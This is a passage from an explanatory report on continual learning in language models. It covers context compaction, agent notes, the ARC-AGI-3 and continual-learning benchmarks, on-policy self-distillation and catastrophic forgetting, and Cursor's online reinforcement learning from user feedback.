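The ratio compares storage space, although Patel calls it a difference in the amount of information stored. It doesn't measure how much the model learned, since a million repetitions of the word "the" would also fill 328 GB. The software computes the cache from the text and the weights, so the cache can't hold more new information than the text does. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so each token in the text carries at most 17 bits, which is about 230 times 0.075 bits.

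The training figure is also a poor measure of learning. If Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, bits per token would have halved and Patel's ratio would have doubled to 70 million, even though the model would probably have learned more.

### When the context is full

Leading models have become very good at finding things in a long context. In one test, a model must find a particular one of eight nearly identical items in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 percent on conversations half as long. The test measures recall, which a model needs in order to learn from a long session, but good recall doesn't guarantee that the model will learn.

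When a session outgrows the context, the usual solution is compaction. The model summarises the work so far, the software clears the context, and the model continues from the summary. Patel complained in 2025 that the coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction, because the summary had left out the reason for it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study in which compaction lost 60 percent of the facts. Repeated summaries make this worse. If each one preserves 90 percent of the important details, ten in a row preserve about 35 percent (0.9^10).

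Another solution is to save the full history outside the context and let the model search it. A million tokens of plain text take up only about 4 MB. However, the model has to recognise that there is something to look up, which Luna failed to do. A third solution is for the model to write notes for later sessions, such as facts, rules or instructions for a task.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can now keep notes from one context window to the next without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary. Astra can also search earlier windows, for example to find an old test result that its notes don't mention.

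### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games that provide the most striking evidence of fast learning within a session. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions. The player has up to five keys, cells to click on and an undo button, and has to find out what they do and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

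The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

(actions a typical successful person needs / actions the model needs)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 percent on that level, so trying everything until something works gets almost no credit.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in May. By September, OpenAI was reporting 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In one run, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. So a model can need an enormous amount of practice in training and still learn some new tasks in fewer actions than a typical person.

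Astra's score depended heavily on what it could retain between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a set-up where Astra kept only the notes it chose to write with one where the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction when a game ran long.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
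| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's notes were unusually precise, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record positions, rules and unfinished plans. But at maximum effort, its score fell by more than a third when it had only these notes. Earlier models used this standard notes-only set-up, so Astra's notes-only score of 62.7 percent is the fairer one to compare with theirs.

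These games are themselves grindable, because they are deterministic and the software can reset them and replay a recorded series of moves exactly. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier benchmarks in the series. The private test games are meant to differ substantially from the public ones, so Astra must have learned a good deal while playing. But each move has an immediate result and the rules stay the same, which makes the games much easier to learn from than a shop, where a price change may take weeks to show its effect.

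### From one job to the next

Learning on the job also means doing later tasks better because of earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured this by running each system twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once without. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

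If a system scores 40 percent without experience and 55 percent with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25 percent.

In one of the six test areas, the model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names. It gets a higher reward for using fewer queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. The table shows the average gains across all six areas for models that either kept their whole history in context or maintained a notepad.

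| Model | Whole history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Sonnet's 25.4 percent was the best result. Purpose-built memory tools did no better than plain history. With GPT-5.4, one tool matched plain history at 20.2 percent, while another reached only 8.6 percent at more than three times the cost. Models often failed to correct early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites other studies in which stored memories made agents' results worse. All the models Asawa and colleagues tested predate GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at using a long context, so the best gain today may well be higher.

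The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles a real job more closely. It has 120 series of five assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent has to meet all of them. In one series, the agent works for a team that makes computer chips. It begins by listing the bug fixes that the team's design lacks, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, and eventually writes a document for customers about chips already sold.

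The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed 23.3 percent of the series, with one chance to revise each assignment after feedback. These results show that agents have trouble with long chains of connected work, but they don't measure how much agents learn from that work. An agent could fail the third assignment because it forgot the first or because the third is hard. The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that separating these causes would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each series.

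Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells a memory system, did include a comparison without memory. Their agents handled requests from simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, an agent wrote a rule for its memory, in the form "when this happens, do that". Each task came up four times. When told only whether it had succeeded, the open-weight model Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks as it did without memory. When also shown the correct series of actions after a failure, it solved 2.6 times as many. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

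This is a useful gain from ordinary feedback, but an easy form of learning, because in the later attempts the agent repeated tasks whose answers it had already received. Even so, of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved only 22 with corrections.

### How good notes go bad

An agent that works for months has to keep its notes up to date, but updating them can ruin them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a stream of grid puzzles and full control over its own notes. The table shows the agent's accuracy with four models.

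| Model | Without notes | Best with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The notes helped at first in every case. By step 400, they were helping only Sonnet, and two of the models would have done better without them.

Another of their experiments rules out bad experience as the cause. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write notes on 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes, with the correct solutions available throughout. It continued to solve the puzzles when it wrote the notes from all 19 at once, but when it revised the notes after each puzzle, it was failing about half of them by the tenth round.

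Zhang and colleagues identify three ways rewriting does this damage. The model may combine cases that only look alike. It may drop the conditions of a rule, as if "give refunds within 30 days" became "give refunds". Or it may see too narrow a range of cases and write rules that fit only those. Each revision starts from the previous version, so mistakes accumulate. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only when there is good reason to. Codex's searchable history follows the first part of this advice by keeping the original records.

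More notes can help. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), agents extracted short lessons from their own work and merged them into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks with the full set of 191 guidelines. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and a strong model kept improving as the researchers added more.

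### Can notes replace practice?

In his 2025 essay on continual learning, Patel argued against notes with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes instructions based on what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone either, reads them and tries to play. No student will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become. In June 2026 he repeated the analogy and wrote that he doesn't think a model can accumulate new skills by passing notes to itself.

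In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to the first essay. He wasn't sure that the method would fail if the student could read millions of tokens of instructions, write programs, and return in exactly the same state as often as the teacher liked. He thought that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He also suggested simple remedies for Patel's everyday complaints. A comment in the code could explain why an optimisation should stay, and if a model learned Patel's writing style only after he had corrected several paragraphs, Patel could begin the next session with examples of those corrections.

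His point about programs has held up well. When ARC Prize tested Astra and let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added others to handle fights and moving guards. A later session could use such programs without working out the rules again. But returning the same student to the same state would work only for a task that can be repeated, such as a saxophone lesson, and not for an election.

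A related view, sometimes called prosaic continual learning, is that better notes will be enough for most practical purposes. A model would keep short notes in its context and store detailed documentation elsewhere. Suppose it had a million tokens of context and reserved half for the current task. If it added 10,000 tokens of notes a day, it would run out of room for them after 50 days. By then a newer model might be available to condense the notes and take over. Developers could also train note-taking directly by rewarding the model for how well a fresh session performs using its notes.

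Some evidence supports this view. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the other's notes than with none, so a company that changed models wouldn't have to start its notes again. But the view also assumes that stronger models will take much better notes. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and its notes improved its accuracy by only two points before they began to do harm.

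The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's comparison between models and people but says it measures "the wrong loop". It argues that training is an outer loop that produces the model, and that a person starting a job is better compared with the inner loop, in which the finished model takes on a new task. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did in its games, which strongly supports this argument. But an employee remembers what she learned the day before, whereas the model starts afresh each session and loses what it learned unless notes or saved records carry it over.

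Researchers disagree about whether this kind of learning is good enough. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects larger versions of current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks models fall short at most useful tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. He also thinks better in-context learning may be the more likely route to that ability.

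### What notes carry well and badly

The answer probably depends on what the model has to learn. The table applies the evidence to a shop like Luna's.

| What the manager learns | Example | How well notes carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which supplier delivers on Sundays | Well, if the model looks them up |
| Rules | When a customer can have a refund | Well, if the conditions stay attached |
| Procedures | How to close the accounts each month | Well for similar tasks, especially as a program |
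| Preferences | How the owner likes emails to sound | Better through examples than descriptions |
| Changing facts | What a competitor charges | Badly, unless someone removes old entries |
| Judgement | Which new products will sell | Badly, as far as anyone can tell |

The evidence for learning from context and notes is strongest for facts and procedures. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found that searching stored text works well for tasks that depend on knowledge, while stored procedures help when they match the structure of the new task. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested written instructions on 382 workplace tasks, and one round of improvements to them raised scores by 3.7 to 6.7 points. Some instructions were useful in many jobs, but others lost their value outside the job they came from.

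The low rating for judgement is partly a guess, because nobody has tested months of experience in a real job. *Continual Learning Bench* does give a hint. Its best system, which had its whole history available, clearly learned when it had to build up a list of radio channels, which mostly requires remembering what it has seen. It learned almost nothing about how its poker opponents played, or from a series of disease studies with misleading patterns. But it got better at predicting sales, so models can pick up some kinds of judgement from context.

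A model can't write down a lesson it hasn't drawn from its experience, and some lessons are hard to put into words even for people. A buyer who has chosen stock for ten years may be right about a new product without being able to say why. A model could search the records of everything the shop has sold, but it would have to work out what they mean afresh in every session. Changing the weights could help most with lessons like these, if training can extract them from so few examples.

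## Moving what was learned in a session into the weights

If a model's weights could absorb what it learned in a session, the lesson would be available in every later session without taking up any context. The obvious method is to save the transcript and train the model on it as in pretraining.

### Why training on the transcript fails

Suppose an AI shop manager refunds a coat that a customer bought two months ago, and the owner replies that after 30 days customers can only have an exchange. Training on this transcript makes both the owner's rule and the mistaken refund more probable. It also teaches the model how this particular conversation continues, but the shop needs the model to apply the rule in later conversations, such as when another customer returns a pair of shoes.

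In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that a model used information much better when the text was in its context than after this kind of training on it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the text of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The trained model answered only 9 percent of questions about the articles fully correctly, and it scored 7 percent on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. With the right article in its context, the model scored 91 and 100 percent.

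Training on new material can also damage older skills, because the same weights serve all of them. This is catastrophic forgetting. Researchers usually measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after training:

forgetting = (score before − score after) / score before

When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model to imitate good answers to chemistry questions, its average score on six general benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 53.4 percent. That average hid a larger drop in following precise instructions, from 74.3 to 35.3 percent, and a slight rise on one test of common sense. When a model learns several tasks in a row, researchers also retest it on the earlier tasks after each new one.

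Part of the problem is that somebody else wrote the training text. The model would rarely have produced those words, so training has to change it a lot to make them probable. Earlier research found that models forget less when they stay close to their original behaviour. The model also can't learn how to recover from its own mistakes from someone else's text.

### How on-policy self-distillation works

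On-policy self-distillation trains the model on its own attempts instead. It relies on the model's ability to learn from its context, and has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task without the session's information. A customer might ask to return shoes after six weeks, for example.
2. The software gives a copy of the model the same task and attempt, along with the session's information. Researchers call this copy the teacher.
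3. The teacher doesn't write an answer. At each position in the attempt, it calculates how probable every possible next token is.
4. Training changes the model's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If this works, the model will later act as if it had the information, even with an empty context. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

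L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the weights that training changes.
- x is the task, and c is the information from the session.
- y is the model's attempt, |y| is its length in tokens, and y_<t is the part before position t.
- π_θ(· | x, y_<t) is the model's set of probabilities for the next token.
- π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) is the teacher's set, which also depends on c.
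- Σₜ adds up the gaps at all positions, and E averages the result over tasks, information and attempts.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between two sets of probabilities p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the next word determines what the customer with the shoes will get.

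| Next word | Model (p) | Teacher (q) | ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| exchange | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gap is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.10) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10), or about 1.08. If an update moves the model to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the gap falls to 0.32. It reaches zero when the two sets are the same. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with p and q swapped in the formula.)

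If the model writes "refund" anyway, the teacher bases its next prediction on text that includes that mistake. So training can also teach the model to correct itself, which it can't learn by imitating a perfect answer.

### A signal for every token

Group-relative training gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Self-distillation compares the model with the teacher at every token, so an attempt of 2,000 tokens provides 2,000 comparisons. The last column of the table works much like an advantage for each possible word. The model's and teacher's probabilities will nearly match at most positions, so the comparisons provide less than 2,000 times as much information as a single advantage, but they show where in the attempt the session's information matters.

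Training needs only one attempt per task because it compares each attempt with the teacher rather than with other attempts. The model can also learn from a failed attempt, even if every other attempt at the task fails.

The method also works without an external checker, but the teacher must have learned the right lesson from the session. If it applies the 30-day rule to faulty goods, which the owner never intended, training will move that mistake into the weights. The loss will still fall just as smoothly, because it measures only agreement between the two copies.

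### Learning from demonstrations

Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher a demonstration (a good answer to the question) and asked it to respond in its own way. They first checked that this produced a suitable teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42 percent of the time without demonstrations and 100 percent with them. The teacher's responses also diverged less from the model's usual ones (0.68) than did those of a model trained to imitate the demonstrations (1.26).

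They then trained the model separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. The baselines were ordinary imitation, imitation followed by extra training to restore general skills, and imitation that gives some tokens more weight than others. Each cell of the table shows the score on the new task, then the average on the six general benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
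|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Imitation | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Imitation, then restoration | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Reweighted imitation | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned each new task best and lost at most one point on the general average. Some forgetting remained, as chemistry training lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.8 percent. The lead on new tasks held when models had up to 128 attempts per question, so the training did more than make existing abilities more reliable.

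The method also worked on the disaster articles, where the model answered 89 percent of the questions fully correctly and 98 percent of the indirect ones. Imitating written answers gave 80 percent on both. But GPT-5 had written the questions and answers, and the teacher saw the correct answer along with the article. When the teacher saw only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89 to 75 percent. Work sessions rarely include correct answers, so 75 percent is the better guide to how well the method would learn from them. It is still far above the 9 percent from training on the text.

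In the experiment closest to continual learning, a single model learned the three skills one after another. With self-distillation, it roughly kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with imitation its performance on each task dropped soon after it moved on to the next.

Larger models benefited more from self-distillation. On chemistry, it did worse than imitation with a model of 3 billion weights, but was four points ahead with 7 billion and seven points ahead with 14 billion. This makes sense, because a model that learns well from its context is also a better teacher. Leading models learn from context much better than any of these three.

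Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as imitation and four times as long. It can also pass on the teacher's habits. Some trained models began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training fixed this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call that a workaround.

### Learning from the model's own experience

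After a day's work, a model may have no demonstration of what to do, only a record of what happened. Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research used such records. Their model plays a game and saves the transcripts. It then reads several of them one at a time, adding lessons such as possible rules and strategies to a list. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with this list in its context.

During training, the software gives the model a recorded game up to some point and has it generate only the next reply. It then compares the reply's token probabilities with the teacher's. It never carries out the move, so nobody has to run the game again. Unlike group-relative training, this method can train a model on work that a developer can't replay. But it can't add evidence that the records lack, so some of the lessons may be wrong.

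The two games were Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the models had to discover them. The table shows the percentage of games the models won in the first round of learning.

| Model, game and experience used | No experience | In context | In weights |
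|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban, raw transcripts | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban, extracted lessons | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, a larger model's lessons | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, its own lessons | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Training on raw transcripts barely helped, even with self-distillation, so the model has to turn its experience into lessons before training can preserve it. Lessons also worked better when trained into the weights than when placed in the context. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model applied the lessons to many recorded situations during training and so could outperform the teacher.

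The improved model then played more games and started another round. Scores kept rising, and by the third round the smallest model's replies on Frozen Lake were about 30 percent shorter. That model's score on an instruction-following test stayed close to where it began over two rounds of training. Training it instead to imitate responses written by the teacher clearly lowered that score. This is weak evidence about forgetting because it comes from one model and one general benchmark.

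The games were also very small. Frozen Lake used a three-by-three grid with two holes. If the start and goal stay in opposite corners, as is standard, there are only 21 possible layouts, so the 128 test maps must have repeated many that the model had already practised on. Although each list of lessons came from at most 50 games, a round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, far more than the few a person would need.

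### Several skills in a row

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a longer sequence. Their teacher sees a correct solution that the model found earlier, so this version does need a checker. They trained a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. The table shows the model's scores before the first stage and after the last.

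| Training | Contest mathematics | Science | Tool use | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| Group-relative | 57.3 | 61.9 | 57.7 | 64.7 |
| Self-distillation, fixed teacher | 34.4 | 70.7 | 9.9 | 61.8 |
| Self-distillation, changing teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed teacher kept the model's original weights throughout a stage. After the mathematics stage, the model scored 56.4 percent on contest problems, compared with 44.7 percent for group-relative training, but it then lost almost all of that gain. Training on tool use left it worse at tool use than before.

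In the last row, the teacher's weights moved 5 percent of the way towards the model's after every update. The model collapsed in the third stage and began to repeat the formatting command that puts a final answer in a box. The mathematics and science tasks had required this command, but the tool tasks used another format. Once the model overused the command, the teacher did too, because it was partly a copy of the model, and this reinforced the error. Reordering the tasks only partly prevented the damage.

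Wang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to how the two methods treat equally good answers. Suppose a model can solve a problem in three ways. A pass/fail reward ideally strengthens all three in proportion to how often the model already uses them, which leaves its style much the same. A teacher that has seen one solution favours that solution and its wording and layout, so the model changes more than it needs to. They prove that, for the same success rate, the teacher's target is at least as far from the original model as the ideal pass/fail target, and further whenever the two targets differ.

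The damage was greatest on tasks fairly similar to the training tasks but not close enough to benefit. Training on mathematics with the fixed teacher improved scores on other mathematics tests, but scores fell from 62.9 to 58.7 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 81.6 to 74.5 percent on logic puzzles.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was ten times higher for self-distillation than for group-relative training. Larger changes are likely to cause more forgetting with any loss function. Self-distillation at a lower learning rate might have learned less in each stage but kept more of it. The results do show that training on a model's own attempts doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, and that a rapidly changing teacher can make forgetting worse. Refreshing the teacher every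 ten updates instead of every one removed most of the damage to mathematics performance in the first stage.

### Models that reason at length

Leading models write long reasoning before they answer, and self-distillation can interfere with this reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on mathematics problems with a teacher that saw the full solution, then tested them on 90 contest problems with 16 attempts at each.

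| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

All five got worse, probably because a teacher that has the solution has nothing to reconsider. When a model reasons alone, words such as "wait" and "but" often come before it checks a step or tries another approach. The teacher assigns these words a low probability, so training makes the model less likely to use them. In one attempt that ended in the right answer, the teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the model did.

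A second experiment suggests that the extra information caused the losses. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when its teacher was a larger model without the solution, but fell to 35.0 percent when the same teacher had the solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution. The models did about as well as before, or better, when they had to answer within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and did worse when they could think for longer.

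Kaur and colleagues didn't test continual learning, and not every reasoning model gets worse. Shenfeld and colleagues raised OLMo-3-7B-Think's score on medical questions from 31.2 to 43.7 percent, and its responses became only 9 percent shorter. Medical answers may depend more on knowing facts than on trying several approaches. This suggests moving facts and short corrections into the weights first when a model learns on the job. According to Kaur and colleagues, Cursor already does something similar when it trains its Composer 2.5 model, by giving the teacher a short hint about what to do differently.

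*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the teacher's internal activity to encourage reconsideration and discourage references to a solution the student isn't given. The trained models reconsidered about as often as the originals, and were more accurate on contest problems than models trained with ordinary self-distillation.

### Limiting the teacher's influence

Another remedy is to move the model only part of the way towards the teacher. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, replace the teacher's probabilities with a target Q between the two:

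Q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1−λ) × q(v)^λ

At λ = 0 the target matches the model's own probabilities, and at λ = 1 it matches the teacher's. In the shop example, λ = 0.5 gives target probabilities of 0.35 for "refund", 0.52 for "exchange" and 0.13 for "nothing". The software chooses λ separately at each token so that the target contains a set share of the teacher's information. This share rises from 25% to 100% over the first 150 updates. A second term in the loss penalises the model for moving away from its original version, because many small steps can add up to a large change.

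Across four models and two tasks, this method beat ordinary self-distillation in seven of eight cases and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.7 points. It also preserved general skills better. The models lost no more than half a point on 73 percent of the general tests, compared with 52 percent for the best of the other methods.

The gain was smaller when Qwen3-1.7B learned two skills in sequence, tool use and then science. The new method finished slightly ahead of ordinary self-distillation on both, but its tool-use score fell 2.0 points during the science stage, compared with 2.1 for ordinary self-distillation. Khamis and colleagues also report large gains on contest mathematics, but they limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Kaur and colleagues found the damage to reasoning only in longer responses, so these gains don't show that the new method avoids it.

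### Adding weights instead of overwriting them

A developer can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of BA is 16, the add-on has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Removing it restores the old model exactly. But while it is in use, it affects everything the model does, and repeated updates to the same add-on can overwrite earlier lessons. Using a different add-on for each job avoids the overwriting, but then something has to choose the right one, and a lesson from one job won't help with another.

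Sparse memory layers make this choice for every token. Each layer has a very large table of trainable entries, and each token uses only a few of them. Training can then change only the entries that are used heavily by the new material and rarely by ordinary text. This suits isolated facts, such as a supplier's delivery days. It is less obvious how these layers would store a change in judgement that should affect many decisions.

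*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines add-ons with distillation. The model has blocks of weights that change at different speeds. Before a fast block changes, the software gives the next slower block a new add-on and trains only that add-on to preserve what the model could do before the change. It then clears the fast block's old add-ons to make room for new learning. In a later stage, called dreaming, the model practises on material it generated itself.

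They tested the first stage on models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, which had to sort short texts such as banking queries into a growing number of categories. It beat several established methods for reducing forgetting, as well as the same design without this consolidation step. But sorting messages is a much narrower task than doing a job, and the model grows whenever it adds weights and doesn't later clear them.

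### Reinforcement learning as learning on the job

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the sceptics about continual learning in the previous section, argues that reinforcement learning could come to resemble the way people learn on the job. If so, developers would need reinforcement learning that works with the amount of experience a job provides, rather than a separate method for continual learning.

On-policy self-distillation gives this argument some support. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

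r = ln π(y | x, c) − ln π(y | x)

This is high if the session's information makes the attempt y more probable, and low if the information makes y less probable. The model's own understanding of the session replaces the checker. An employee learns from a correction in a fairly similar way. She understands what the owner said and can apply it to other cases, so she doesn't need to make the same mistake eight times and compare the results.

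Both kinds of training still used far more examples than a single correction provides. The medical training used about 20,000 examples, and the smallest round of training on the games used 1,280 recordings. In principle, a model could invent its own practice cases from one correction, such as a hundred customers with different late returns. This would replace real experience with computation, as Greenblatt's argument requires, but only for lessons the model has already understood. The model couldn't learn this way from a result it can't explain, such as a new product that fails for no obvious reason.

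### From four tasks to six months of work

The experiments are small compared with both the leading models and real jobs.

| Study | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 14 billion | Three skills |
| Dong and colleagues | 8 billion | Three rounds of one game |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | Four skills |
| Kaur and colleagues | 8 billion | One skill |
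| Khamis and colleagues | 7 billion | Two skills |
| Behrouz and colleagues | 8 billion | Growing sets of categories |

Patel estimates that a leading model has 5 trillion weights, about 360 times as many as the largest of these. Size may well help, as it did in the chemistry experiment. The short sequences are a more serious gap. Wang and colleagues trained in four stages, with 170 updates in total, and each stage covered one kind of task with clear answers. A shop manager deals with suppliers, staff and customers on the same day, and some of what she learned last month is no longer true.

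Short sequences also can't rule out slow forgetting. Suppose a model updates its weights after each of the 130 working days in six months, and loses 1 percent of its remaining older skills each time. It would still have 96 percent of them after four updates, but only 27 percent after 130. A model that lost 0.1 percent per update would have 88 percent left after 130. The two models would be hard to tell apart after four updates, when they would differ by less than four points. After 50, the first would have kept 61 percent of its older skills and the second 95 percent. Each of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments ran on a single GPU, so a university could afford a test of that length on a small model.

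## Updating a deployed model from its users, and testing it as it changes

By 2025, Cursor was updating the weights of a deployed model several times a day. It has now done this with both Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor trains the two models on what users do with their output, which makes them the clearest working example of learning after release.

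### Learning from accepted suggestions

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which came to more than 400 million requests a day. The user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it and keep typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

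0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 60 percent chance of acceptance earns +0.35 on average. One with a 10 percent chance earns −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors.

The training software then applies the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[ R(s, a) ∇ ln π(a | s) ]

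R is the reward, J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action. ∇ is the direction in which to shift the weights. The update works as in group-relative training, except that it uses the reward instead of the advantage.

The formula doesn't use a group of attempts. Nobody restores a programmer's screen to see how she would have reacted to a different suggestion, so Tab's task isn't resettable in Patel's sense. The number of users makes up for this, because similar situations, such as finishing a loop, recur in different people's files, and the luck in any one reaction averages out. Credit assignment is also easy, because each attempt is a single suggestion.

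The theorem holds only for actions the current model has chosen. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next update. In 2025 each round took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

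### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trains Composer in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that the hardest part to simulate is the user, because it is much easier to copy a computer than the person who directs the work. In March 2026 they described a second kind of training that uses real sessions:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
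2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
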